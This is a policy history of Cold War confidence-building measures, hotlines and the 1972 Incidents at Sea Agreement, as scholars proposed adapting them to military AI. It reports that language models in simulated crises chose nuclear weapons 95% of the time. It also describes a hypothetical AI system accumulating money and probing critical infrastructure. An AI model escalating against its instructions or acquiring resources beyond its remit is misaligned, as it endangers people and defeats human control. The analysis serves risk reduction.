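# Cold War Confidence-Building Measures Proposed for Military AI, 2019–2022

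## What confidence-building measures are and who proposed them for military AI

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that states take, alone or together, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a war. States share information, give advance notice of military activities, or agree on rules of conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union developed most of the classic CBMs during the Cold War. Between 2019 and 2022, a small group of mostly American security scholars proposed adapting them to military uses of artificial intelligence.

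Those who proposed these measures had in mind incidents such as an autonomous vessel firing on a rival's ship while patrolling disputed water. An autonomous vessel selects some of its own actions after launch without a human directing each one. The rival's government has to respond without knowing whether somebody ordered the shot, the software misread a radar return, or the vessel did exactly what its programmers told it to do in a situation they had not foreseen. Ignoring an ordered attack may invite another, but shooting back after a malfunction starts a fight that nobody wanted. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pose nearly this question in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They add that the problem predates AI, since a government can never be sure that a human captain acted on orders either.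 With an autonomous system, though, the shot may not reflect any human's intention.

Milder incidents with uncrewed vehicles have already happened. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and cut in front of an uncrewed aircraft, which would have broken a US–Russian agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. None of these incidents led to war, and they are better evidence about how states treat uncrewed machines than about machines that make their own decisions.

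### The definition and its border with arms control

Horowitz and Scharre define confidence-building measures (CBMs) as unilateral, bilateral or multilateral actions that build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, mostly through transparency, notification and monitoring. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), puts more emphasis on the fact that CBMs are voluntary. She explains in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that this makes them hard to verify, and that a state can carry them out selectively, deceive its partners or change course when its domestic politics shift. However, a state may be willing to join only because CBMs are voluntary.

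Arms control agreements go further than CBMs by requiring states to forgo or limit the development, possession or use of certain weapons. A CBM for autonomous ships would let every navy build as many as it liked, and would cover only how the ships behave near other countries' ships or what their owners tell neighbouring countries. This freedom is much of the appeal of CBMs for AI. Horowitz and Scharre compared AI to the computer and the internal combustion engine, and thought it unreasonable to expect militaries to do without it.

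Both they and later writers take their classification from Marie-France Desjardins, who wrote a critical study of CBMs in the 1990s. She distinguished four types:

- information-sharing and communication, such as a hotline between capitals
- inspections and observers, such as foreign officers who watch an exercise
- "rules of the road" for military operations, such as the distance ships keep from each other
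- limits on readiness and operations, such as a border strip that troops stay out of

The AI proposals are mostly of the first and third types. Horowitz and Scharre list thirteen options, none of which is an inspection, perhaps because software is hard to inspect. The last type overlaps with arms control, and so does part of their list. One option is a ban on uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. A state that accepts the ban forgoes a weapon, which is arms control by their own definition. Their reasons for calling it a CBM, which stretches the term slightly, include that no state had deployed such a platform, to their knowledge, and that states could reverse the commitment later.

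The United States and the Soviet Union used confidence-building measures before the measures had that name. They agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches, an agreement that a recent article in Lawfare takes as a model for AI. The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972. Diplomats adopted the term "confidence-building measure" at the 1975 Helsinki Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, where 35 states agreed to exchange information about military activities. Three more measures followed at the end of the Cold War: the 1986 Stockholm agreement on notice and inspection of military exercises, the US–Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987, and a 1988 agreement on notice of ballistic missile launches.

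Horowitz and Scharre illustrate how much such measures can achieve with an example from outside the Cold War. India and China had several CBMs for their disputed Himalayan border, but these did not prevent the clashes of 2020. Both sides did mostly refrain from using firearms, as their agreements of 1996 and 2005 required, and that probably kept deaths down.

### The dangers the proposers named

A machine-learning system learns from examples and can fail badly when conditions differ from them, a weakness the proposers called brittleness. Militaries are especially exposed to it because some of the events that matter most to them are so rare. For instance, there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system. Horowitz and Scharre worried just as much about systems that work as designed. A government can tell a human captain to defend its territorial claims without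 starting a war, and rely on the captain to work out what that means when something unexpected happens. An autonomous system of the kind they described follows its programming even where the rules no longer make sense, so commanders who send one into a crisis limit their own options in advance.

Competition could make this worse. Test and evaluation (T&E), which checks that a system works as intended before a military fields it, takes time. A military that suspects its rival of skipping steps has a reason to skip them too, which gives the rival the same reason. Imbrie and Kania, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned in December 2019 that powers might rush out systems that were unsafe, untested or unreliable. Horowitz and Scharre called the same dynamic a race to the bottom on safety. They thought "arms race" was the wrong term because military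 spending on AI was still fairly modest. Their historical evidence is uneven. Self-driving cars and airliner autopilots are decent parallels, because the hurry to beat a competitor does seem to have raised the risk of accidents. Germany's wartime spending on jets and helicopters that matured only after 1945 is a weaker parallel, because it mostly shows that haste can waste money.

Horowitz himself later replied to this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), pointing out that militaries want their weapons to work and that a weapon with large safety flaws does not work well. His reply is probably strongest in peacetime, when a year's delay does little harm. According to the 2021 report, the pressure to cut corners is worst just before and during wars.

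Horowitz and Scharre also worried about speed, which could cause trouble even if every system worked. Chinese authors had written of a battlefield "singularity" and American authors of "hyperwar", both meaning combat so fast that people can no longer follow it and hand control to machines. This could happen even if no government wanted it. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors fielded machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Every campaign includes friendly fire, civilian deaths and poor judgment, but at human speed somebody usually has time to step in before such an error spreads. Horowitz and Scharre pointed to financial markets, where fairly simple trading algorithms have already reacted to one another in ways their owners did not foresee.

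One reason to make a vehicle autonomous is that it keeps working when it loses contact with its controllers. But while it is out of contact, headquarters cannot recall it if political leaders agree on a ceasefire. The proposers again had a precedent from before computers, the Battle of New Orleans. British and American troops fought it after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled so slowly.

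In a 2021 article in the Washington Quarterly, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn distinguished three ways military AI could lead to a conflict that nobody chose. A system may malfunction. A leader or operator may use a working system in a way that the other side mistakes for a bigger step than it was. Or uncertainty about how algorithms behave may disrupt the signals states use to warn and reassure each other. The second and third routes lead to what strategists call inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although no leader intended it.

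Most faults would be less serious. Puscas contrasts a mistake in mission planning, which need not raise tensions, with a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis. Dangerous faults could occur without futuristic equipment. Ryan Fedasiuk observed in CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (April 2022) that American and Chinese nuclear command systems still required a human decision, while the defensive systems aboard warships did not.

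### What has changed since 2021

Part of this reasoning depended on the limits of AI at the time. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in January 2021 that the most advanced systems had "no ability to understand broad guidance" and nothing like common sense. They cited a critique of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as support. Fedasiuk called AI "profoundly fragile" even under ideal conditions.

The first of these statements is wrong as a description of AI in late 2026. General-purpose language models can carry out long tasks from loosely worded instructions, though they may not use that latitude as a commander would want. When researchers at King's College London ran language models through simulated international crises, the models opted for nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). That is weak evidence about a military system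 that engineers have built and tested for one job, and the article argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. Still, the worry is no longer that a machine can't make sense of an instruction to hold a line without starting a war, as was the case in 2021, but that it may understand the instruction and escalate anyway.

The rest of the 2021 account is less dated. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still lists brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack among the operational risks of military AI. It treats them as design problems that operators cannot fix in the field, and calls for developers to document known failure modes before the military awards a contract. Horowitz also still expects unpredictable errors in situations an algorithm's training did not cover, and thinks any AI for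 nuclear early warning would have to learn from simulated attacks.

The place of human confidence has changed in his account. He describes three stages in the life of a military technology. At first people trust it too much and stop looking for its errors, as happened in 2003 when false confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of targets led to friendly fire. After some disappointments they trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their trust eventually matches its performance. He calls the model notional, and there is too little evidence on AI in nuclear forces to test it. The model implies that the risk peaks when enthusiasm leads people to field a system before anyone has fixed its reliability problems, and better technology alone does not rule that out.

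The case for CBMs also depends less on AI's weaknesses than writing from 2021 suggests. Better models could be much less brittle, but they would not fix a lost radio link, and they could well make combat even faster. A foreign captain looking at an uncrewed ship still could not tell what its software will do next, or whether a person chose its last action.

### The proposals

The proposals came from a small circle with close ties to government. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kahn, who worked with him there before moving to the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote or co-wrote five of the nine main texts between them, so the agreement among the texts is less impressive than agreement among nine independent texts would be. Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted its directive on autonomy in weapons, and Horowitz went on to run a Pentagon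 office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024.

Imbrie and Kania made the first of these proposals in a policy brief called *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. In a shorter version, CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, they suggested starting with common definitions and Track II dialogue, in which experts talk without representing their governments. Their Cold War model was the permissive action link, a coded lock against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States developed and offered to share. They acknowledged that helping a rival make its AI safer could allow the rival to field effective AI weapons sooner.

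The next text, *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020), covered the full range of Cold War confidence-building measures. States usually learn how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of war by fighting with it. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued that dialogue could speed up this learning if states adapted the old measures to new conditions. The CNAS report appeared on January 12, 2021, eight days before Joe Biden's inauguration. On the same day, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), which argued that the new administration could promote cooperation on military AI and still pursue American military leadership.

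That March, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, took up part of the idea in a chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It called for rigorous testing, international standards of practice, limits on specific applications and discussion of the risks with competitors. It wanted talks with China's military in particular, to "discuss AI's impact on crisis stability", as quoted in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. The commission did not want a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It argued that a ban would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of these systems, as Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports.

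In November 2022, as Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine, Kahn's *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* narrowed the proposed measures to a joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. Puscas, also writing in 2022, widened the scope to military AI in general and proposed mapping the risks before choosing measures.

| Date | Authors | Cold War model | Request |
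|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Imbrie and Kania | Permissive action links | Shared definitions, unofficial talks, common testing standards |
| September 2020 | Horowitz and colleagues, in Orbis | The CBM toolkit as a whole | International dialogue on what military AI changes |
| January 2021 | Horowitz and Scharre, for CNAS | Mainly the Incidents at Sea Agreement | Study of thirteen options, from expert talks to limits on AI in nuclear forces |
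| January 2021 | Horowitz and Kahn, in the Bulletin | CBMs, with the Incidents at Sea Agreement among the references | Cooperation on military AI under President Biden |
| March 2021 | NSCAI | Closest to superpower talks on strategic stability | Talks with competitors, standards, testing, some limits on use |
| Late 2021 | Horowitz and Kahn, in the Washington Quarterly | CBMs in general | American leadership in AI through CBMs |
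| April 2022 | Fedasiuk, in Foreign Policy | Cold War false alarms, as a warning | US–Chinese ground rules against AI accidents |
| November 2022 | Kahn, in War on the Rocks | Superpower cooperation on nuclear danger | Joint declaration on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 2022 | Puscas, for UNIDIR | Helsinki 1975 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement | Risk mapping, then talks among many parties on possible CBMs |

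In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, also called in the New York Times for more rules between the Chinese and American militaries, including rules on AI. He too drew on the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

Horowitz and Scharre offered the longest of these lists, with thirteen options, as preliminary ideas for research and discussion. They said they were not specifically advocating any of them, and they discussed possible drawbacks as well as benefits. Five years later Horowitz was somewhat more favourable to CBMs. He still said they were no panacea, but he developed two of the thirteen options at length: an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launch.

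## Crisis hotlines

The hotline, a standing direct link between governments for use in a crisis, is the oldest of the Cold War models. Washington and Moscow set theirs up because their messages had travelled so slowly during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 26, 1962, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy, offering to send no more arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade it. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the heading of the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). The White House received the translation at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, according to another copy of the telegram, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy to the White House.

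The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph company's messenger to carry its messages. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador's recollection that his staff could only pray the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. When the Soviet government agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, it sent its answer through diplomatic channels and also read it out on Radio Moscow, hoping that the Americans were listening. According to CIA's *Message from Moscow*, the monitored broadcast reached the White House before the official version. Kennedy (1962) replied to the broadcast "even though the official text" had not arrived, as he wrote in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*. Radio worked because both leaders were willing to make the acceptance public, but it would have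 been useless for a private concession.

The strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link to American officials in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, according to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Both governments proposed one in 1962, but the Soviet proposal was part of a disarmament package that Moscow would not split up, according to the State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In December 1962 the United States proposed the link again as a separate measure. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement in June. No new technology or argument had appeared in the meantime, so the fright of the missile crisis probably led them to agree.

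### How the 1963 link worked

The hotline between Washington and Moscow connected teleprinters, machines that type out text sent from far away, not the famous red telephones. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963; copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists) required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

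The planners first considered a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that the planners chose text because a live conversation could have raised the risk of war through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts or bad translation. A leader reading a printed message had time to consult advisers and think about a reply.

Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated the message. The United States therefore sent Moscow four sets of English-language teleprinters, and the Soviet Union sent Washington four Russian-language sets, each with a year's supply of spare parts. The Soviet Union also bought four sets of encoding machines from the United States. Each government made the tapes that held the encryption keys for its own messages and gave them to the other country's embassy in its capital.

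The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on August 30, 1963. Washington's first test message was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", while Moscow sent a poetic description of a sunset, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. For almost four years, the line carried New Year's greetings but no substantive messages, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*.

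The cable crossed several countries and was easy to cut, so the two governments agreed in September 1971 to add satellite circuits. Under the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union (FAS), they kept the old circuits running until the new ones worked, which took until January 1978. A companion agreement on nuclear accidents named some of the situations in which they would use the line. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which were faster than teleprinters and, according to the treaty archive of UNT Libraries, could send maps, charts and drawings. These are useful when two militaries disagree about where a ship or an aircraft was. Email followed in 2008, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020).

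### What leaders did with it

Historians know of eleven episodes during the Cold War in which either side used the hotline. The best documented is the Six-Day War of June 1967, because the United States has declassified the messages. Israel, backed by Washington, was fighting Egypt, Syria and Jordan, backed by Moscow. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first message on June 5 at 7:47 a.m. Washington time, and the Pentagon received it twelve minutes later. The White House had no terminal until Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended there. By June 10 the two sides had exchanged twenty messages, according to the Office of the Historian's *217. Editorial Note*.

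The exchange of June 8 is the closest to the situations the AI proposals address. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carrier aircraft were flying towards it. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, according to the State Department documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Kosygin, who had not yet heard of the attack, replied that he had passed the information on to Egypt. The hotline probably lowered the risk of a misunderstanding, but Johnson knew exactly what the aircraft were doing and why, which a leader may not know about a malfunctioning drone.

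Two days later Kosygin used the same line to send an ultimatum. If Israel did not stop fighting, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Johnson's written replies were calm, but he moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the territory it wanted.

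Simon and Simon point to a further problem that day. A KGB officer had orders to find out from an American official over lunch how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the lunch took place too late to matter. If the leaders' exchange had gone badly that morning, Moscow would have decided without this information, because the leaders could exchange hotline messages faster than their officials could gather it. Something similar could easily happen after an accident with an autonomous weapon, when the leaders can talk within minutes but the engineers need days to find out what the software did.

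Other uses were further from the line's original purpose. Henry Kissinger wrote that he and an aide sent a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter used the hotline in 1977 to push arms control talks along, and in 1979 to object to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in what he called the toughest message of his presidency. Leaders did not use the line during the three weeks of rising tension before the 1967 war.

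Simon and Simon (2020) point out in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that ordinary diplomatic communications were as fast as the hotline by the late 1960s. They think leaders kept using it because it had become a symbol, and that a leader who chose a private channel reserved for emergencies signalled a wish to be trusted for the moment and invited the other to do the same. This is plausible, and would explain why the same words were taken more seriously on the hotline than in an ambassador's note. However, they tested the idea on only two crises, those of 1967 and 1973, and both ended well. They acknowledge that their method is for finding possible causes. It can't show how often the hotline fails to create trust.

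### Versions for AI

In a CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre propose two kinds of communication that resemble a hotline. The first is a channel between militaries. If a navy sent an autonomous vessel into contested water, the other side could ask how it would behave, and the navy could explain. Talking privately would let both sides go into detail without having to look tough in public. Horowitz and Scharre add that such talks are hardest to hold when trust is lowest, which is when they are most needed. The second is a line for responding to incidents in real time, which they mention only in a parenthesis, as a possible part of an agreement on autonomous systems.

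CATALINK, a nuclear communications project of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, is meant to let leaders of several nuclear powers exchange short messages over simple, robust equipment after ordinary networks have failed. Miller quotes the strategist Desmond Ball, who judged in 1991 that the Moscow–Washington line would not survive a nuclear exchange. A Harvard group had reached a similar conclusion in 1983. CATALINK would help with an AI incident mainly if the incident had also damaged normal communications, for instance during a large cyberattack.

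Ruhl's version is the broadest, covering civilian as well as military AI. It could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. In his military example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. In his civilian example, China learns that an AI system built in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Ruhl also proposes that the two governments warn each other about large AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Such warnings go well beyond a hotline and would involve revealing information the governments may prefer to keep secret.

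The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a more detailed design after President Trump's visit to Beijing. China's foreign ministry had announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, but they had no dedicated channel for AI incidents at the time. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh, 2026) provisionally recommends a voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft of AI models, misuse by non-state groups and unintended effects across borders. An incident would have to endanger life or property badly enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, would not count.

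The State Department would run the American side of the channel with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would be its counterpart, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. Karson and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, because messages would then reach technical experts sooner. The two sides would follow a three-tier framework for when and how to use the channel, based on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

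The proposal uses civilian hosts because military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations worsen. Civilian hosts make sense for a stolen AI model but suit the drone incident much less well, since neither CAISI nor the Cyberspace Administration would know why a naval drone had fired, and a single shot might not require a large-scale response. The proposal would also leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, but after a drone fires, the other side would call because it doesn't know whether the act was hostile.

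### How much a line could help after a drone fires

In this example, an autonomous drone fires on a rival's patrol ship, which has automatic defences. The times in this table are illustrative, although the fifteen minutes for sending and translating the message is close to the twelve minutes that Kosygin's first message took to arrive.

| Time after the first shot | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The ship's defences return fire |
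| 10 seconds | The drone is destroyed and the exchange ends |
| 10 minutes | Both military headquarters have a first report |
| 30 minutes | The drone's owner writes that nobody ordered the attack and that its other drones are returning to base |
| 45 minutes | The rival's leader reads the translated message |
| 3 hours | The rival's leader decides whether to bomb the drone's base |

No hotline could affect the first ten seconds. If several drones on each side were programmed to return fire, the exchange might spread to all of them before anyone in either capital knew about it. The hotline becomes useful after 45 minutes, when the rival's leader still has more than two hours to decide whether to strike. This window depends on people making the decision at human speed. If the leader felt compelled to strike within half an hour, perhaps because a second attack seemed to be coming, the message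 would arrive too late.

The message also has to be believed. Bayes' rule shows how far it should change the mind of a leader who at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Assume that a government whose drone really did malfunction would say so 95% of the time, and that a government which ordered the attack would tell the same lie 60% of the time. These numbers are again illustrative. The probability of an accident, given the message, is then:

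(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.61

The leader has learned little, because a liar would often have sent the same words. If the message were hard to fake, so that only 10% of deceivers could send it, the probability of an accident would rise to 90%. The result also depends on the leader's initial estimate. A suspicious leader who first put the chance of an accident at 20% would raise it to 28% after the first kind of message and to 70% after the second.

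A hotline on its own mostly delivers unverified claims quickly. To make a claim credible, the sender has to include something that the other side can check or that a deceiver would not want to do. In 1967, for example, when the Soviet press accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which found no sign of American involvement, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. After a drone incident, the owner could recall its other drones, which the rival could see on radar, or let the rival keep and examine the wreck. The software's logs would be weaker evidence, because the owner could alter them.

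Silence is also evidence. With the first set of numbers, a leader who expected a message and received none should lower the probability of an accident from 50% to 11%, because an innocent government would nearly always have sent one. If unrelated disputes keep the sender from using the line half the time, whether or not it is innocent, silence lowers the probability only to 43%. When a government often refuses to talk for political reasons, its silence is less alarming, but the line is also less useful.

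### Whether anyone answers

The United States and Russia already have a hotline for cyber incidents, which they agreed to set up in June 2013. Such incidents, like the actions of autonomous weapons, can be hard to trace to anyone's decision. The link's best-known use came in 2016, when the Obama administration warned Moscow about interference in the American election. Simon and Simon mention only that Obama reportedly used "the hotline", but American press reports identified it as the cyber link and dated the message to October 31, eight days before the vote. The message went through, but Washington was objecting to something it believed Russia was doing on purpose, so the case is little evidence of whether the link could clear up an accident.

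Hotlines between the United States and China have a more discouraging record. American officials considered a hotline to Beijing as early as 1971, but the two governments did not agree on one until 1998. A Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries followed in 2008. Karson and Koh report that calls on the 1998 line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island in 2001. Their account is much weaker evidence than the declassified messages of 1967, and they do not specify who placed the calls or how long the callers waited.

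The Belgrade case is closest to the drone example because the United States said the bombing was a mistake. China's government did not accept that explanation. A faster hotline would not have changed that, since Beijing doubted that the Americans were telling the truth.

A more basic problem with the Defense Telephone Link is that, according to Karson and Koh, a caller must give 48 hours' notice. In the drone example the rival's leader decides after three hours, so the call would come almost two days too late. Karson and Koh add that China did not use the link when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. China never formally suspended the link, but its foreign ministry announced in 2022 that China was cancelling several related military talks. The balloon example also has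 support from the Pentagon, which stated that it had asked for a secure call between the two defence chiefs on February 4, 2023, right after shooting the balloon down, and that China had declined.

In 2020, American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl counts this as a success. It suggests that the two militaries can use a hotline to calm a fear that has grown over weeks, but there is less evidence that they can use one in the first hours after a shooting.

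A line that officers use every day may work better. The United States and Russia set up a military line over Syria because their aircraft were flying in the same airspace, and Miller cites press reports that officers used it as often as ten or twelve times a day. Karson and Koh want something similar for AI, with regular exchanges outside emergencies so that staff on both sides know each other and the procedures. But officers dealing with Syria had an immediate reason to call, while officials responsible for AI incidents might go months without one. Routine exchanges would give them practice, but a government that wants to show its anger could still stop answering, as happened in 2022.

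## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) gave American and Soviet crews rules for avoiding collisions when there was too little time for a hotline to help. It also gave their navies a routine way to complain afterwards. Horowitz and Scharre used it as their main model for AI confidence-building measures.

### Collisions and slow diplomacy

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov built up the Soviet Navy until it could follow American ships far from Soviet shores. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian David Winkler blames this build-up in *Cold War at Sea* (2000) for the incidents of the 1960s. Ships bumped each other, and both sides' ships and aircraft made threatening runs at the other's forces. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a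 Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low over American ships. *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021) counts the crash among several near misses that year. Moscow could easily have suspected that the Americans had shot the bomber down.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, two months before that crash, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to FAS. The danger was clear in the meantime, and Bahney and colleagues attribute the delay to poor relations between the two governments.

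The White House prepared for the talks with the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), which ordered the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to set out the issues, possible American proposals, likely Soviet positions and a negotiating plan. John Warner, then under secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow that October. The delegations reached a provisional understanding that met all the main American aims, partly because the Soviet side agreed to postpone the question of encounters between aircraft, which Warner had no authority to discuss.

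Warner expected Moscow to want something on aircraft before it gave final approval. The papers in Helmut Sonnenfeldt's *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971) show that the White House aide thought continuing the talks was probably in the American interest, but wanted another study first to protect "operational and intelligence interests". Each navy spent much of its time watching the other at close range, and neither wanted rules that would prevent this.

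Negotiators finished the text at a second session in Washington in May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, puts the total negotiating time at two sessions of nine days, and credits naval staffs with holding a practical discussion away from political attention. That is a fair description of the sessions themselves, but the declassified papers show that the White House, the State Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had a say between the two sessions.

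### The relation to SALT I

Warner, by then secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow. It was separate from the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), although Horowitz and Scharre describe it as part of them. SALT I produced two accords, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, and Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both on May 26, according to the State Department's *211. Editorial Note*. The naval agreement, signed a day earlier, was the work of different negotiators and has its own number in the American treaty series, 7379. It was one of several agreements the two governments had prepared for the summit, on subjects including space, health and the environment.

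INCSEA was not part of the SALT accords, though the two are easy to confuse because they came out of the same summit. The SALT accords limited missiles and took two and a half years to negotiate. INCSEA did not limit the size or weapons of either navy. If it had been part of SALT, it would suggest that rules of conduct have to be tied to limits on weapons, which the AI proposals were meant to avoid.

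### The rules

The agreement began with the international collision rules, which every ship was already supposed to follow. These tell two ships on crossing courses which one must give way. A captain who wanted to disrupt an aircraft carrier could exploit them by steering into a position where the carrier had to turn away just as it was launching aircraft. So the agreement added rules for encounters between navies:

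- Ships had to avoid interfering with the other side's formations, and formations had to avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic.
- A ship on surveillance had to keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger the ship it was watching.
- Ships could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges.
- Pilots had to use the greatest caution in approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They could not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
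- A ship had to signal when it was manoeuvring close to the other side, and warn of submarines exercising nearby.

The ban on simulated attacks addressed the most dangerous ambiguity, because a gun crew practising its aim on a passing ship looks the same from that ship as one about to fire. The signals let a crew explain what it was doing without a shared language. The navies supplemented the international code with signals of their own, such as one that meant "I am engaged in oceanographic operations".

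Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test. A committee of the two navies met within the first year and found a gap in the rules, which covered only military vessels. In May 1973 the two governments signed a protocol promising not to make simulated attacks on each other's non-military ships.

The agreement required captains to keep a safe distance but did not specify one in metres. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the Americans resisted and the two sides never agreed on any. A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, but ships need more room at high speed or in bad weather, and a captain could have harassed an opponent from just outside the limit. The agreement relied instead on trained officers to recognize dangerous seamanship. It also had no specific provisions for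 uncrewed craft, a gap that mattered when the United States lost a drone over the Black Sea in 2023.

### How a complaint travelled

Under American rules in force in 2022, the captain had to report a violation within 15 days. The regional naval command then examined the encounter, along with any photographs or video, and Navy headquarters reviewed the case before the next annual meeting. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) told commands to report an encounter if they were in doubt. It noted that an encounter could look safe and professional and still break the agreement, and that a simulated attack from beyond visual range might leave nothing to photograph.

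The two navies exchanged information on incidents, including complaints, through the naval attachés in each other's capitals. Their delegations met once a year to review the cases. The agreement provided no judge and set no penalties, so a navy that wanted the other to change its behaviour had to persuade it, usually by showing a pattern of incidents, and had to listen to the other side's complaints in return.

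The hardest documented test of this routine came in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States sent a landing ship, the USS Harlan County, to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between April 11 and 18 and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed within eight days. The annual review was due to open in Moscow on May 12.

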